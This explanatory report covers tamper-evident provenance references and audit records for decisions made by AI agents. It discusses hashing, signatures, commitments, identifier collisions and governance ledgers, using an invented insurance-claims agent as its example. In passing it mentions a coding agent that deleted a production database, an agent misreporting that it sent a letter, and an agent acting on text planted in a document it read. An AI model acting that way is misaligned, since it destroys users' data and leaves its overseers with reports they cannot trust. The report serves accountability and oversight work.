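# Machine-readable provenance references for autonomous system decisions, and the cryptography that makes them tamper-evident

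## What a provenance reference is and why ordinary logs do not suffice

A provenance reference is a short machine-readable identifier that links a decision by an autonomous system to a stored account of that decision. It is used like the case number on an official letter, except that a computer can derive it from the stored data, so anyone who holds the data can check that the reference matches it without trusting the sender. Most specifications of such references for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision) date from 2026, though the cryptography they rely on is decades older.

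The running example is an invented case in which an insurer uses an AI agent to decide household claims. A customer claims for water damage, the agent refuses, and the refusal letter carries a reference of 64 letters and digits. That format comes from *Action Reference* (Etcheverry and Ives, 2026), which specifies an identifier for agent actions. *Action Reference* is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. Such drafts lapse after six months and are not standards. The insurer is the operator, the party that runs the system and usually keeps its records. The customer is an observer, as is any auditor, regulator or court that later looks at her claim.

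The 64 characters reveal nothing about the claim themselves, but they lead to the evidence record. This record holds the inputs (her claim form, a plumber's report), the version of the policy the agent applied (the rules it works under, not her insurance contract), any approvals, the action and the result. The governance history is the ordered sequence of approvals, policy changes, audits, exceptions and overrides that applied to the system up to that decision. It can show who approved the rule on slow leaks, whether an audit found the agent misreading plumbers' reports, and whether anyone acted on that finding. It is useful to distinguish the reference, the evidence record and the governance history because a reference can match its evidence record even when the governance history is seriously flawed.

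An observer with the letter in her hand may ask four things:

1. Is this the right record? The insurer could produce the file of another claim, or of an earlier decision on hers.
2. Has it changed since? Someone could have rewritten the reason for refusal after she complained.
3. Does everyone see the same history? The regulator might get one version and the customer another.
4. Is anything missing or false? A supervisor may have overruled the agent off the books, or the recorded reason may never have been the real one.

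These questions get harder in that order. Fairly simple cryptography can establish whether the record is the right one and whether it has changed, provided the customer kept her letter. To check whether everyone sees the same history, outsiders have to compare what they hold. Cryptography mostly can't determine whether anything is missing or false.

### What the insurer's own log leaves open

Most companies would answer her from a log, a file or database table to which their software adds a line for each event. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) lists five faults of such logs as evidence. Kamimura is an advocate who has also drafted a companion protocol for trading records, and VAP is an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement (version 01, July 2026). Still, each fault is easy to test against the example of the insurer.

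First, entries are mutable. A database administrator can change "late notification" to "gradual damage" without leaving any trace in the entry. The order of entries is also uncertain because nothing links an entry to its neighbours, so the insurer could insert an approval on Friday and make it appear to precede Tuesday's refusal. There is no proof that the log is complete, so an auditor who finds no overrides in March cannot tell whether there were none or someone deleted them. The insurer alone controls the whole log. Outsiders cannot check its integrity independently, since every check runs through the insurer, the party under examination.

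Ordinary logs are inadequate mainly because a single party, the operator, controls them. Editable entries would matter much less if a neutral body kept the log. Kamimura points out that an auditor has to trust that the logging software worked, that nobody edited the entries afterwards, that no entries are missing, and that the timestamps are accurate. Those assumptions are hardest to accept when the operator has a reason to prefer a flattering record, which is when the audit matters most.

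The list is slightly overstated. Many firms copy their logs to write-once storage or to an outside contractor, and an old backup can expose an edit. But the customer has no access to the backup and only the insurer's word that it exists.

Ordinary reference numbers have the same weakness. An insurer assigns a claim number, which leads to whatever the insurer's database holds under that number today. Etcheverry and Ives start from the observation that a third party cannot verify a database key or a system-specific event number without trusting the system that issued it.

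Kao, who works on records for clinical trials and other regulated uses of AI, raises a problem other than tampering in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2026). Log entries vary in length, so their size leaks information even to people who cannot read them. An unusually large entry may indicate a medical image or a long clinical note. An insurer's files would have the same problem.

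### Digests and signatures

The repair starts with a hash function, which turns data of any length into an output of fixed length, called a digest. The glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likens the digest to a fingerprint of the file. SHA-256, one of the functions in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), always produces a 256-bit digest, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Its digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalised, the digest begins 185f8db3, and the remaining characters show no resemblance either. Once the customer obtains the evidence record, she runs the same function over it and compares the output with the digest in her letter. The two will differ if even one comma in the record has changed.

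This assumes that the insurer hashed the whole record. Etcheverry and Ives hash only the four fields that identify the action, so under their scheme someone could change the stated reason for refusal and the reference would still match.

How sure is the comparison? NIST defines three properties, each a claim that some search is computationally infeasible:

- Preimage resistance: given a digest, nobody can find an input that produces it.
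- Second-preimage resistance: given one record, nobody can find a different record with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: nobody can find any two different records that share a digest.

Someone who wants to swap the record after the letter has gone out must defeat second-preimage resistance. But the insurer writes the record, so it could prepare two versions in advance, one citing late notification and one citing fraud, and adjust both until their digests matched. It could then send the letter and decide later which version to show. This requires only a collision, which takes about 2^128 brute-force attempts to find for a 256-bit digest, compared with about 2^256 for a second preimage. Both are infeasible, but the security arguments for these systems rest mostly on collision resistance because the party under suspicion is often the one who wrote the record.

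Preimage resistance also lets the insurer print the digest on a letter without disclosing the file. This works only when the file is hard to guess. If it had only a few hundred possible contents, anyone could hash them all and see which one matched.

Anyone can compute a digest, so a digital signature is needed to show who vouched for the record. The insurer keeps a private key, publishes the matching public key, and signs the record's digest with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. If the record changes, its digest almost certainly changes too, as NIST explains in the standard, and the signature check fails. Kao relies on the usual formal assumption that an attacker who can obtain valid signatures on messages they choose still cannot produce one for a new message.

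That assumption concerns attackers who lack the private key. The insurer has the key, so it can sign a second version of the record, and the new signature will be as valid as the old one. The signature does make it hard for the insurer to disown a record that it signed and someone else kept. Kamimura notes, however, that operators may protect their keys badly, and that an outsider may have no independent way to connect a key to the organisation that supposedly owns it. If an AI agent made the decision, the record must separately state the model version and settings, because a valid signature identifies only the key.

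Hashes and signatures make changes to a record detectable but do not prevent them, so the record is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. The insurer can still overwrite its own database, and only someone who has kept the old digest and compares it with the record will detect the change. For this claim, that person is the customer, who kept the letter containing the digest. If a customer has thrown the letter away, the insurer can replace the record, digest and signature together without being detected. Even when a comparison reveals a mismatch, it shows only that the record and the letter no longer agree, not who altered what or what the original said.

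"Infeasible" means only infeasible by any method now known. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model needed about 60 hours. The attack cut the work of recovering a private key in the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, and the designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process.

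No production system was affected, and the second attack that Anthropic announced worked only on a version of the cipher AES shortened from ten rounds to seven. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson judged it no threat to the full cipher and thought it more telling that the model had found nothing stronger. Neither attack was on a hash function. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* (December 3, 2026), however, reports worry among prominent figures in cybersecurity and digital currencies. A claims file may have to stand up in court in twenty years, so it is sensible to follow Kamimura's recommendations that systems should be able to change algorithms and that the makers of long-lived records should consider the post-quantum signature standards NIST issued in August 2024.

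### Commitments and decision pipelines

The idea of using cryptography to hold automated decisions to account predates AI agents. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) argues that publishing source code does not help much. Publication may expose trade secrets or show tax cheats what auditors look for, and a person who has read the published rule still cannot tell whether anyone applied it to her. The paper instead aims to guarantee procedural regularity, which means that an authority decides every case under the same rules, fixes those rules before it knows whose cases will come up, and can reproduce each result from the rules and the inputs. If chance plays a part, no interested party should control it.

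Their main tool is the cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. An agency computes a short value from its decision software and publishes it, for example in a newspaper, without revealing anything about the software. Later the agency can disclose the software together with an opening key, and anyone can confirm that it is the software the agency committed to. The agency also commits to the inputs and outcome of each case. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, then lets the public verify that the committed rules, applied to the committed inputs, give the committed outcome. The agency need not open any of these commitments unless a court orders it to.

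Kroll and colleagues worked out how the scheme would apply to the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year. The results first announced for the fiscal-year 2012 lottery were wrong because of programming errors, and some would-be immigrants suspected favouritism in the lottery generally. The software drew its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw to check the result. Under the redesign, outside organisations or the applicants themselves would contribute to a random starting value, and the State Department would publish commitments to its code and inputs before the draw.

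The paper acknowledges that an envelope cannot stop an agency from sealing nonsense in it, destroying the opening key or refusing to hand the key over. An observer will then know that something is wrong, but not what. The suggested remedy is that a court may assume the worst about the missing contents, as it can when a litigant destroys evidence.

Pauline Kim raised a harder objection in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), arguing that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in social processes outside the code. Kroll and colleagues had already granted part of this, writing that procedural regularity does not make a rule a good one. In the insurer's case, commitments could satisfy the customer that the agent treated her claim like everyone else's, but they would not show that the rule on slow leaks is fair.

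Procedural regularity also requires a procedure with clear boundaries. To make a decision reproducible, an authority has to capture every interaction between the software and its surroundings as an explicit input. This is manageable for a lottery but much harder for a claims agent that buys a photo assessment from one company and rainfall data from another. To address this problem of many hands, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, proposed recording the whole decision pipeline, including the chain of inputs leading to a decision, the nature of the decision, its later effects, and the organisations responsible at each step. If a faulty sensor in somebody else's system caused the refusal, such a record would let an investigator trace it back. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, extended this approach to human as well as technical steps,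 from before a decision until after it. Their approach is close to what this report calls the governance history.

Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of capturing provenance data. Programmers can write the recording into each application, which captures only what they thought to include. Alternatively, the underlying platform can record every data flow, which misses less but produces enormous volumes of data. Neither method can capture what an employee was thinking.

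Singh and colleagues also saw that these records might incriminate the parties who would keep them. An insurer or a supplier has good reason to keep records that clear it and little reason to keep the rest. They listed secure logging, verification and attestation (proof of what software a machine is running) among the relevant techniques, but left their design to others.

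## How a short identifier is computed and resolved

The insurer could have put any of several kinds of identifier on the refusal letter. They differ in how much the customer can check without the insurer's help.

An assigned identifier is issued without reference to what the record contains, so the customer can use it to check almost nothing. Claim number 48213 is an example, and so is a UUID (universally unique identifier), a 128-bit value that software usually picks at random so that two systems almost never choose the same one. Serial numbers do run in order, so policyholders who compare their letters have grounds for asking questions if two of them hold number 48213 or if a whole run of numbers never turns up. Random UUIDs and digests have no sequence in which a missing record would leave a gap.

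A located identifier gives a place to look, such as a web address or a registry entry. The customer can confirm that something is there, but with an ordinary web address she cannot tell whether it has changed since last week, because whoever runs the server can change what it returns.

*Trustless Provenance Trees* (Moore, 2026) describes AnchorRegistry, which Moore founded. The registry is kept on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can rebuild the whole registry from the blockchain's public event logs, without the company's servers, and see when each entry was added. But the company submits every entry from its own account, so no one can tell from the blockchain alone whether a user requested an entry or the company acted by itself. To address this, Moore has the user's browser generate a secret key that it never sends. The browser hashes the key together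 with the entry's identifier, and the company publishes the hash with the entry. Whoever later produces the key proves that they started the entry.

The remedy is weaker than Moore's proof suggests. He treats a user who disowns an entry but cannot produce the key as making a false accusation. But the program on the blockchain checks only that the published value is not zero, so a company acting alone could write a random value there. An honest user who disowned that entry would have no key to produce.

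A content-derived identifier is a digest, so anyone who has the data can check it offline. How much a match proves depends on which data was hashed.

### Computing an action reference

Etcheverry and Ives compute their identifier, action_ref, from four text fields. The rules below are from version 03, dated 15 August 2026.

- *agent_id* is a stable name for the agent that carried out the action. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, the field names C.
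- *action_type* is a label for what the agent did, such as "payment.send".
- *scope* is what the agent meant to act on. Any text will do as long as it is not empty.
- *timestamp* is the time in UTC, to the millisecond.

Software then writes the four fields as JSON, a text format for named values that most web services use. Programs can write the same data differently in JSON, for example by adding a space after each comma or changing the order of the fields, and any such difference changes the digest completely. Everyone therefore has to convert the data to its canonical form, a single agreed byte sequence, before computing the digest. Etcheverry and Ives adopt the rules in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman published as RFC 8785. Those rules remove the spaces between elements, sort the fields by name, write numbers as JavaScript does (4.50 becomes 4.5)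 and encode the result in UTF-8, the usual way of turning text into bytes. RFC 8785 is an informational document rather than an IETF standard, but several open-source programs implement it.

The published example concerns an agent that issued a signal about bitcoin. Its canonical form is one unbroken line:

`{"action_type":"oracle.signal","agent_id":"nexus-agent-xa12.onrender.com","scope":"BTC","timestamp":"2025-05-18T11:40:31.000Z"}`

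The last step is to run SHA-256 over those bytes and write the output in lower-case hexadecimal, which gives the 64-character reference:

`fdd7f810499f06be24355ca8e2bfb8c4b965cc80c838f41fa074683443d89f5a`

Two separate implementations, a Python library and Node.js's built-in functions, reproduce this value exactly, according to a test set from Ives's AgentGraph project.

Many computers store time as a count of milliseconds since the start of 1970. In that format, the line above would end in `"timestamp":1747568431000}`. The action and the instant are the same, but the bytes differ, so SHA-256 returns an unrelated digest and an observer who hashes the text form will reject the reference. The internet's standard for dates also accepts several text forms for the same moment, including 11:40:31Z, 11:40:31.000Z and 11:40:31+00:00. Canonical JSON does not reconcile them because it treats a timestamp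 as an ordinary string. Etcheverry and Ives therefore allow only one text form, with three decimal places in the seconds and a final Z. However, they use the millisecond count for the time field of authorization_ref, their companion identifier for the approval of an action, so a programmer who implements both identifiers has to use both formats.

Such slips can happen by accident. Rundgren and colleagues show how a program that reads "07:45:10Z" into a date object and writes it out again can produce "07:45:10.000Z". Their rules also leave accented letters unchanged. Unicode allows the é in "José" as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical but hash differently. Etcheverry and Ives note that ordinary JSON software produces the right bytes for plain English text. However, Python's standard function adds spaces and leaves the fields unsorted unless the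 programmer changes its settings. An observer who finds a mismatch should rule out a formatting bug before accusing anyone of tampering.

### What the reference leaves out

Only the four fields go into the hash, so the insurer could change even the verdict or the policy version and the hash would still match. The draft's test suite includes a case with the same reference but a different state, which Etcheverry and Ives label a known design property.

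Etcheverry and Ives want a policy gate (the component that allows or blocks an action), a screening service and an auditor to compute the same reference separately, so that each can find the others' records. The gate is supposed to compute the reference before it returns its verdict, so the verdict cannot be an input. An insurer could partly work around this by labelling the action "claim.refuse" instead of "claim.decide", which would bind the reference to the refusal but not to the grounds for it. It could also try to put a digest of the agent's full intent in the scope field, but Etcheverry and Ives forbid this because an observer would then have to fetch another record before recomputing the reference.

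A competing Internet-Draft, *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (Schrock, 2026), instead defines a separate list of required "material" fields for each type of action and hashes those fields. The resulting reference binds more of the content, but people have to agree on a list for every type of action, including one for claim refusals.

Another weakness is that two actions by the same agent, with the same label and scope, get the same reference if they fall in the same millisecond. This may never happen when one agent works through claims in turn. But if an insurer runs many copies of an agent under one name and always writes "household-claims" as the scope, about 11,000 decisions spread at random over a day are enough to make the chance of two sharing a reference about even. Putting the claim number in the scope field removes the problem, but Etcheverry and Ives leave that to the operator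 and recommend only a prefix naming the system that issued the reference.

The reference also doesn't fully hide the fields it is computed from. Someone who knows the agent, the label, the scope and the date can find the time of day by hashing them with each of the day's 86.4 million milliseconds until the digest matches. A single graphics card does this in under a second. Someone who knows the time could likewise test a list of claim numbers to see which one a reference belongs to. The usual defence is to add a random secret value before hashing, but the draft allows exactly four fields and none of them is meant for this.

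The same inputs always give the same reference, so a dishonest party can replay an old, genuine action receipt (the signed record of one agent action) as if it belonged to a new event. Etcheverry and Ives concede that the reference alone does not prevent this. For full protection, they also require authorization_ref, which ties the action to one particular approval, and an operator-independent signature over the whole receipt. That signature would also expose a changed verdict, if the signed record includes it. The basic fields they recommend for every receipt are the reference, its four inputs and some version labels, but not the verdict.

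Etcheverry and Ives claim that the scheme is independent of the operator, provided that the operator discloses all four fields and does not use a private internal number as the agent's name. Even then, recomputing the reference confirms only that the digest matches those four values. Anyone can compute a valid reference for an action that never took place. To show that the operator did not invent or backdate an action, an observer needs outside evidence, such as a timestamp from a system the operator does not run.

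### A digest of the whole record

The alternative is to hash the whole record. Brandes (2026) does this in *Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* for amendments to clinical trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and the same construction also works for decisions by AI agents. Each record holds the change itself, digests of the sources, the version of the rules that produced it, and explicit lists of what the record does and does not assert. Software puts the record into canonical form and hashes it. If the insurer used this method, the hash would no longer match after any change to the verdict or the reasons.

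The resulting digest cannot be stored in the record it covers. If the insurer computes the digest of the finished record and pastes it into a field at the bottom, the record gains 64 characters and its digest changes. Replacing the old digest with the new one changes it again. The insurer would have to find a value that is the digest of the record containing that value. Each guess has a one in 2^256 chance of being right, so nobody will find it.

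Brandes therefore keeps the digest beside the record: in the package's list of files, in the database, and in a header that the web server sends with the file. Signatures face the same problem, and Rundgren and colleagues describe a different solution for them. The signature stays in the record, and the checking software removes that field before it canonicalises the rest. An insurer could easily overlook the problem when the evidence record includes a copy of the refusal letter and the letter bears the digest of the evidence record. In that case, the insurer has to hash a copy of the letter with the reference left blank.

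A whole-record digest can be computed only once the record is complete, so it cannot link the records that systems make before and during a decision, as action_ref does. Correcting the record also changes its digest. An insurer could sensibly print both identifiers, using action_ref to find related records and the digest to check this one.

A matching digest is not evidence that a record is true. In the first sets that Brandes published, nine of the thirteen records reporting that a trial had deleted its explanation for stopping were wrong. The software had never stored the later version of those entries and treated the missing file as an empty field. Checking the digests would not have revealed the error, because the records had not changed since publication. The registry's own description of the change, which each record also included, exposed the error because it did not mention the explanation.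 Brandes issued a corrected set and left the old one in place with a notice attached.

### How short is too short

Reading 64 characters over the telephone is tedious, so operators will be tempted to print only the first or last few. How short the identifier can be depends on the acceptable risk that two records share one. If an identifier has N possible values and n records are assigned values at random, the chance that at least two records match is about 1 − e^(−n²/2N). It reaches one half when n is about 1.18√N. By the same formula, 23 people have about an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

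| Hexadecimal characters | Bits | Records for a 50% chance that two match | Attempts to match one existing identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 77,000 | 4.3 billion |
| 12 | 48 | 20 million | 280 trillion |
| 16 | 64 | 5 billion | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 64 | 256 | 4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^77 |

Eight characters are too few even if everyone is honest, because a large insurer soon reaches 77,000 claims. An insurer that prepares two versions of a record in advance needs roughly the 50% figure in attempts to make their identifiers match, not the much larger figure in the last column.

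The best-documented failure of short identifiers is in PGP, a system for encrypting and signing messages. Each PGP key has a 160-bit fingerprint, and for years people referred to keys by its last eight hexadecimal digits, the short key ID. In 2014 Eric Swanson and Richard Klafter used graphics cards to generate a counterfeit key matching each short ID in the "strong set", a large group of keys whose owners had vouched for one another. The Register's *EVIL researchers dupe EVERY 32 bit GPG print* (2014) reported that each counterfeit took about four seconds.

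Two years later, fake keys appeared on the public servers where people look up keys. Someone had made a key with the same eight-digit short ID, 00411886, as the real key of Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. According to Vice's *Wave of Spoofed Encryption Keys Shows Weakness in PGP*, many of the fakes seemed to come from the 2014 project. The Register (2016) printed the real and fake fingerprints of another kernel developer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, which match only in the last eight digits, 6092 693E, and cited one estimate of 20,000 fakes.

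These fakes could fool software as well as people. The Evil 32 researchers' page, *Check Your GPG Fingerprints*, shows the program GPG requesting one short ID from a server and importing two different keys. *Stop it with those short PGP key IDs* (2016), by a Debian developer, describes a fake key with signatures that appeared to come from the same three people who had signed the real one. Whoever made it had evidently faked the signers' short IDs too. A service that calculated chains of trust between keys used short IDs internally, so it could not distinguish the real chain from the fake one.

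Doubling a key ID's length to 64 bits does not stop someone who can choose both keys from giving them the same ID. null program's *The Long Key ID Collider* (2019) presents two keys that share the long key ID 992A5EEE1D1049FA.

The developers of the Linux kernel argued over the same question in December 2024. Git, which stores their source code, identifies each change by a 40-character digest, and the developers usually cite the first twelve characters. Uytterhoeven (2024), in *Increase minimum git commit ID abbreviation to 16 characters*, pointed out that the kernel's repositories held more than 13 million objects, close to the square root of the number of possible prefixes, and that accidental matches were imminent. He added that Git lengthens an abbreviation when it is ambiguous in the author's own repository, which does not help if the clash arises later in someone else's. Torvalds replied,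 in a message that Uytterhoeven quotes, that only about an eighth of those objects are commits, the recorded changes people cite. His objection is a good one, because the formula gives about a 26% chance of a match among 13 million objects but only 0.3% among his 1.3 million commits.

That addresses accidental matches, but someone can still create one deliberately. In *Colliding with the SHA prefix of Linux's initial Git commit*, Cook reports making a commit whose identifier starts with the same twelve characters as that of the oldest commit in the kernel's history, which 590 later changes cite as the source of a bug. A program that varied the blank space at the end of the commit message found the match in about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Several tools that read those citations automatically could not handle a clash, and Cook kept the commit out of the main kernel for fear of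 breaking others.

The developers kept the rule of "at least 12 characters". In a documentation patch, Cook explained that the short form is for human readers, and that anyone who finds two commits with the same short form should tell them apart by the commit's title, which follows the digest in brackets. A script by Levin (2025) uses the title to recover the full digest. Titles resolve accidental clashes well, but a forger can copy a title.

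An insurer's references have to withstand deliberate attempts to produce a matching record. At Cook's speed, matching an existing 16-character identifier would take one card about 45 years, or a thousand cards about 16 days. An insurer that could prepare both versions of a record would need only a few billion attempts to make their identifiers match. A short prefix is fine for finding a file, but the check should use the full digest. Brandes does roughly this, with a twelve-character prefix in each record's name and the full digest published separately. On a letter, the full digest fits in 43 characters if it is written with digits, upper- and lower-case letters and two extra symbols, and a printed square barcode would save the customer from typing it.

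### Who answers the lookup

Resolving an identifier means finding the record it refers to, and someone has to do this. The insurer resolves a claim number, and whoever controls the domain at the time resolves a web address. Etcheverry and Ives define no lookup service for action_ref, so the customer with the 64-character identifier on her letter has to write to the insurer and ask for the file.

A file cannot be reconstructed from its digest. Some file-sharing networks, such as IPFS, accept a digest as an address, but the request succeeds only while some computer on the network still holds a copy and offers it. The records that Brandes publishes classify changes to trials in 109 places, and 29 of those classifications depend on earlier registry data that the package identifies by digest but does not include. A reader has to get that data elsewhere, and can then use the digest to confirm that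 it is the right data.

Suppose the insurer goes out of business five years after the refusal. The claim number can no longer be looked up, and the web address stops working or, worse, somebody buys the lapsed domain and serves whatever they like from it. But if the letter carries a digest of the whole record, the customer can get a copy from anyone who kept one, whether a reinsurer, a regulator or the liquidator, and check it herself without having to trust them. An action_ref would be much less useful, since it would match any file with the same four fields, whatever the verdict.

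Several things can keep a lookup working for longer. Brandes deposited the trial records in a public archive under two DOIs (digital object identifiers, which publishers can redirect when a web address changes). One always leads to the latest set and the other to a fixed version. An insurer needs both kinds of link, because a customer may want the current state of her claim or the record exactly as it stood when the letter went out. On Brandes's own website, identifiers from replaced sets still return the original bytes, with a pointer to the successor. The server also sends the digest with each record, so a reader can check a citation without downloading the file again. Brandes reports one flaw, that a stored copy of a response may carry an outdated notice about whether the record is still current. The demonstration has only 97 records and is less than a year old, so it cannot show how well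 such links keep working over decades.

Searching the index run by Moore's company and reading the blockchain directly can also give different results for the same entry. When the company rules an entry fraudulent, its index hides that entry and everything attached to it, but the blockchain keeps them all. An observer who gets an empty result should therefore check which source it came from.

Unlike trial registries, claims files contain medical details, addresses and bank accounts, so the insurer cannot put copies in public archives to make sure that one survives. The safest course is to send the customer the evidence record with the refusal letter, or at least the parts she is entitled to see. If the insurer withholds some of it, it would have to hash the parts separately, because she could no longer recompute a digest of the whole record.

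## What the evidence record holds and how an observer reads it

Once the customer has confirmed that the evidence record matches her letter, she will want to know what the agent did and on whose authority. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose that every action by an agent should leave a record with eight fields. One of their motivating cases is a coding agent that deleted a production database. Investigators of such an incident have to establish which command ran, which safeguard checked it and whether a person approved it. For the refused claim, the eight fields might look like this:

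| Field | What it records | In the water-damage claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed, as a tool name and arguments | Refuse claim 48213, ground "gradual damage" |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version | Slow-leak rule, version 7: allow |
| Human approval | Whether a person authorised the action, who, when, and what they were shown | None |
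| Execution | The exact command or call that ran | Set status to "refused" and send the letter |
| Effects | What changed, or the error that came back | Status changed, letter sent |
| Context provenance | The sources used, with their digests, and whether this was a test or the live system | Claim form, plumber's report, live system |
| Code provenance | Digests of the agent program, its tool software and any add-on skills | Three digests |
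| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, and the authority it passed on | Intake agent, claims up to £5,000 |

Intent and execution are separate fields because the software between the model and the outside world can alter a proposal or carry it out wrongly. The effects field holds the observable outcome, because an agent may report that it sent a letter when the mail server rejected it. The approval field includes the prompt the approver saw, because a supervisor who clicked "yes" under "Refuse claim 48213?" approved something different from one who had the plumber's report on screen. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend that the approver sign the specific action, since anyone who can write to the record can type in a supervisor's name.

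The code field's list of digests does not cover the language model. Another company often hosts the model and can update it without changing any of the insurer's files, so the insurer has to record the model version separately.

### Leaving out the model's reasoning

The recorder stores what the model proposed to do, but not the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they act. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude this reasoning, even though an investigator would want to read it, because it varies between providers and model versions and is therefore a poor basis for a stable record. Logging it also raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid it.

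If the agent misread "joint failed last week" as gradual damage, the record contains the report it received and the resulting refusal, but not the misreading. The insurer has to put the reason for refusal in the arguments of the proposed action, as in the table, because no other field is guaranteed to contain it.

Other designs record part of the reason for an action without keeping a transcript. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, separates three questions: whether the action was permitted, what the agent did, and why it believed it should act. To help answer the third, the record refers to a history of the agent's memory in which software labels each item by source and quarantines anything that did not come from the user. An auditor could then discover that an agent carried out a permitted action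 correctly, but did so because of text planted in a document it had read.

*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a system in which an agent declares what it intends to do before it acts, and separate software compares the declaration with what happened. A mismatch counts as a critical audit finding, and the agent may not continue until a person has dealt with it. The comparison doesn't require access to the model's reasoning, but an agent can accurately declare an action that is based on a mistake.

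### From one decision to a governance history

The refusal record names version 7 of the slow-leak rule. An observer may also need to know who approved version 7, for which claims, and whether anyone later objected to it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators must find out which version of the model answered, what instructions it had, and who had authorised it. In many organisations this information is scattered across software logs, configuration files and email threads.

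The proposed ledger records human decisions alongside technical events. An Approval event authorises an action, such as releasing a model version. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from the normal controls for a stated period or purpose. An Attestation records that somebody vouches for a claim, such as that an evaluation was complete. Each event names the person responsible and gives their reasons, any conditions, and references to supporting documents.

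Each event also contains the digest of the one before it, which makes the ledger a hash chain and fixes the order of its entries. Events carry shared identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment (one particular installation of the system), so an auditor can take the deployment identifier from the refusal and read, in order, every event that carries it. Software can test some rules, for instance that an Approval comes before every deployment of a high-risk system. A supplier that will not open its ledger can publish a signed pointer to an event along with a few harmless fields, such as the model version and the digests of the files involved.

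The common fields do not include a policy identifier, so an insurer would have to add one. Ojewale and colleagues also caution that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. If refusals doubled in the week after version 7 took effect, the ledger would show when both happened, but people would still have to find out why refusals rose.

Sato's draft covers policies in more detail. It is an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement, and the details here come from version 05, dated 18 August 2026. An enforcement component sits between the agent and whatever the agent can act on. It checks each action against the rules, logs the result, and signs a summary called the Session Audit Record when each session ends. Each rule check records the rule's identifier and version, the web address of the law or article it implements, and a digest of the full rule set active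 at the time.

Human decisions and audits go into the log too. When the agent refers a case to a person, the log identifies the person and the decision, and the session summary counts the cases in which a required reason is missing. Other entries record the start and end of each scheduled audit, the number of findings, and any access given to outside auditors. If the insurer misses the date it set for reviewing a policy's rationale, the software logs the missed review and sends an alert.

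When an agent's authority changes, each entry refers back to the one that led to it. If the insurer revokes the agent's authority halfway through a claim, the entries record, in order, the revocation, the work the agent left unfinished, the start of recovery, a person's decision to complete or undo that work, the issue of new credentials, and the return of authority. A reference to a missing entry suggests that someone suppressed or lost it. Sessions have serial numbers, so a gap in the numbers raises the same suspicion. A session can list an earlier session as its cause, but this is the enforcement component's own assertion, so Ojewale and colleagues' caution about causes also applies here.

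Sato also provides for policies that go out of date. One type of entry records that a legislature has amended the law behind a rule. Another records that a new ruling has changed how that law is interpreted, although its text is the same. The software must write the entry before it suspends the rule.

However, the draft contradicts itself by requiring an append-only store for these entries but also requiring the software to change them. Once the insurer resolves a conflict over an amended law, the software must update the original entry in place, recompute the session's digest, and sign it again. An observer who had kept the earlier digest would see a mismatch that looks exactly like tampering. Adding a new entry that refers to the old one would avoid this.

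A regulator may care less about one claim than about whether the insurer has its AI systems under control at all. Hillier (2026), in *AI Governance Verified*, proposes an attestation for the whole organisation instead. An assessor compares the insurer's claims with evidence in eight areas:

- an inventory of AI systems, including any that staff use without permission
- the classification of uses by risk
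- the origin of models and data
- limits on which AI applications people may use
- controls on prompts and outputs
- identity and access
- logging
- the response to incidents

Each of the eight areas receives one of three levels. "Documented" means that policies exist and someone is accountable for them, "Operational" means that people carry them out, and "Adversarial-ready" means that the controls withstand attack. The evidence must cover at least three consecutive months for the first level, six for the second and twelve for the third. Hillier describes the attestation as monthly, so successive ones would presumably cover overlapping periods. The overall level is the lowest that any area receives, unless the attestation specifies otherwise. A new attestation supersedes the previous one without removing it, and the assessor can revoke an attestation but not delete it.

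The customer could not look up her claim in such a document, and it would contain nothing about slow leaks, but it could give her some reason to believe that the insurer keeps proper logs. The assessor must be independent of the insurer and must not have installed or run the systems being assessed. Hillier states, however, that the standard does not address whether those systems are correct or safe. The same evidence is supposed to produce the same result every time, but the draft leaves out the scoring method, so outsiders could not easily repeat the assessment. Hillier's company, Certisyn, has a commercial interest in the scheme and has filed an intellectual-property disclosure with the IETF that names the draft and invites licence enquiries.

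### Before, decision and after

An insurer that writes a single record after the event can make the approval fit the outcome. Etcheverry and Ives therefore divide the account of an action into three records with the same action_ref. The pre-execution record commits the agent to a particular action, the decision record contains the authorisation, and the action receipt, written afterwards, shows what ran.

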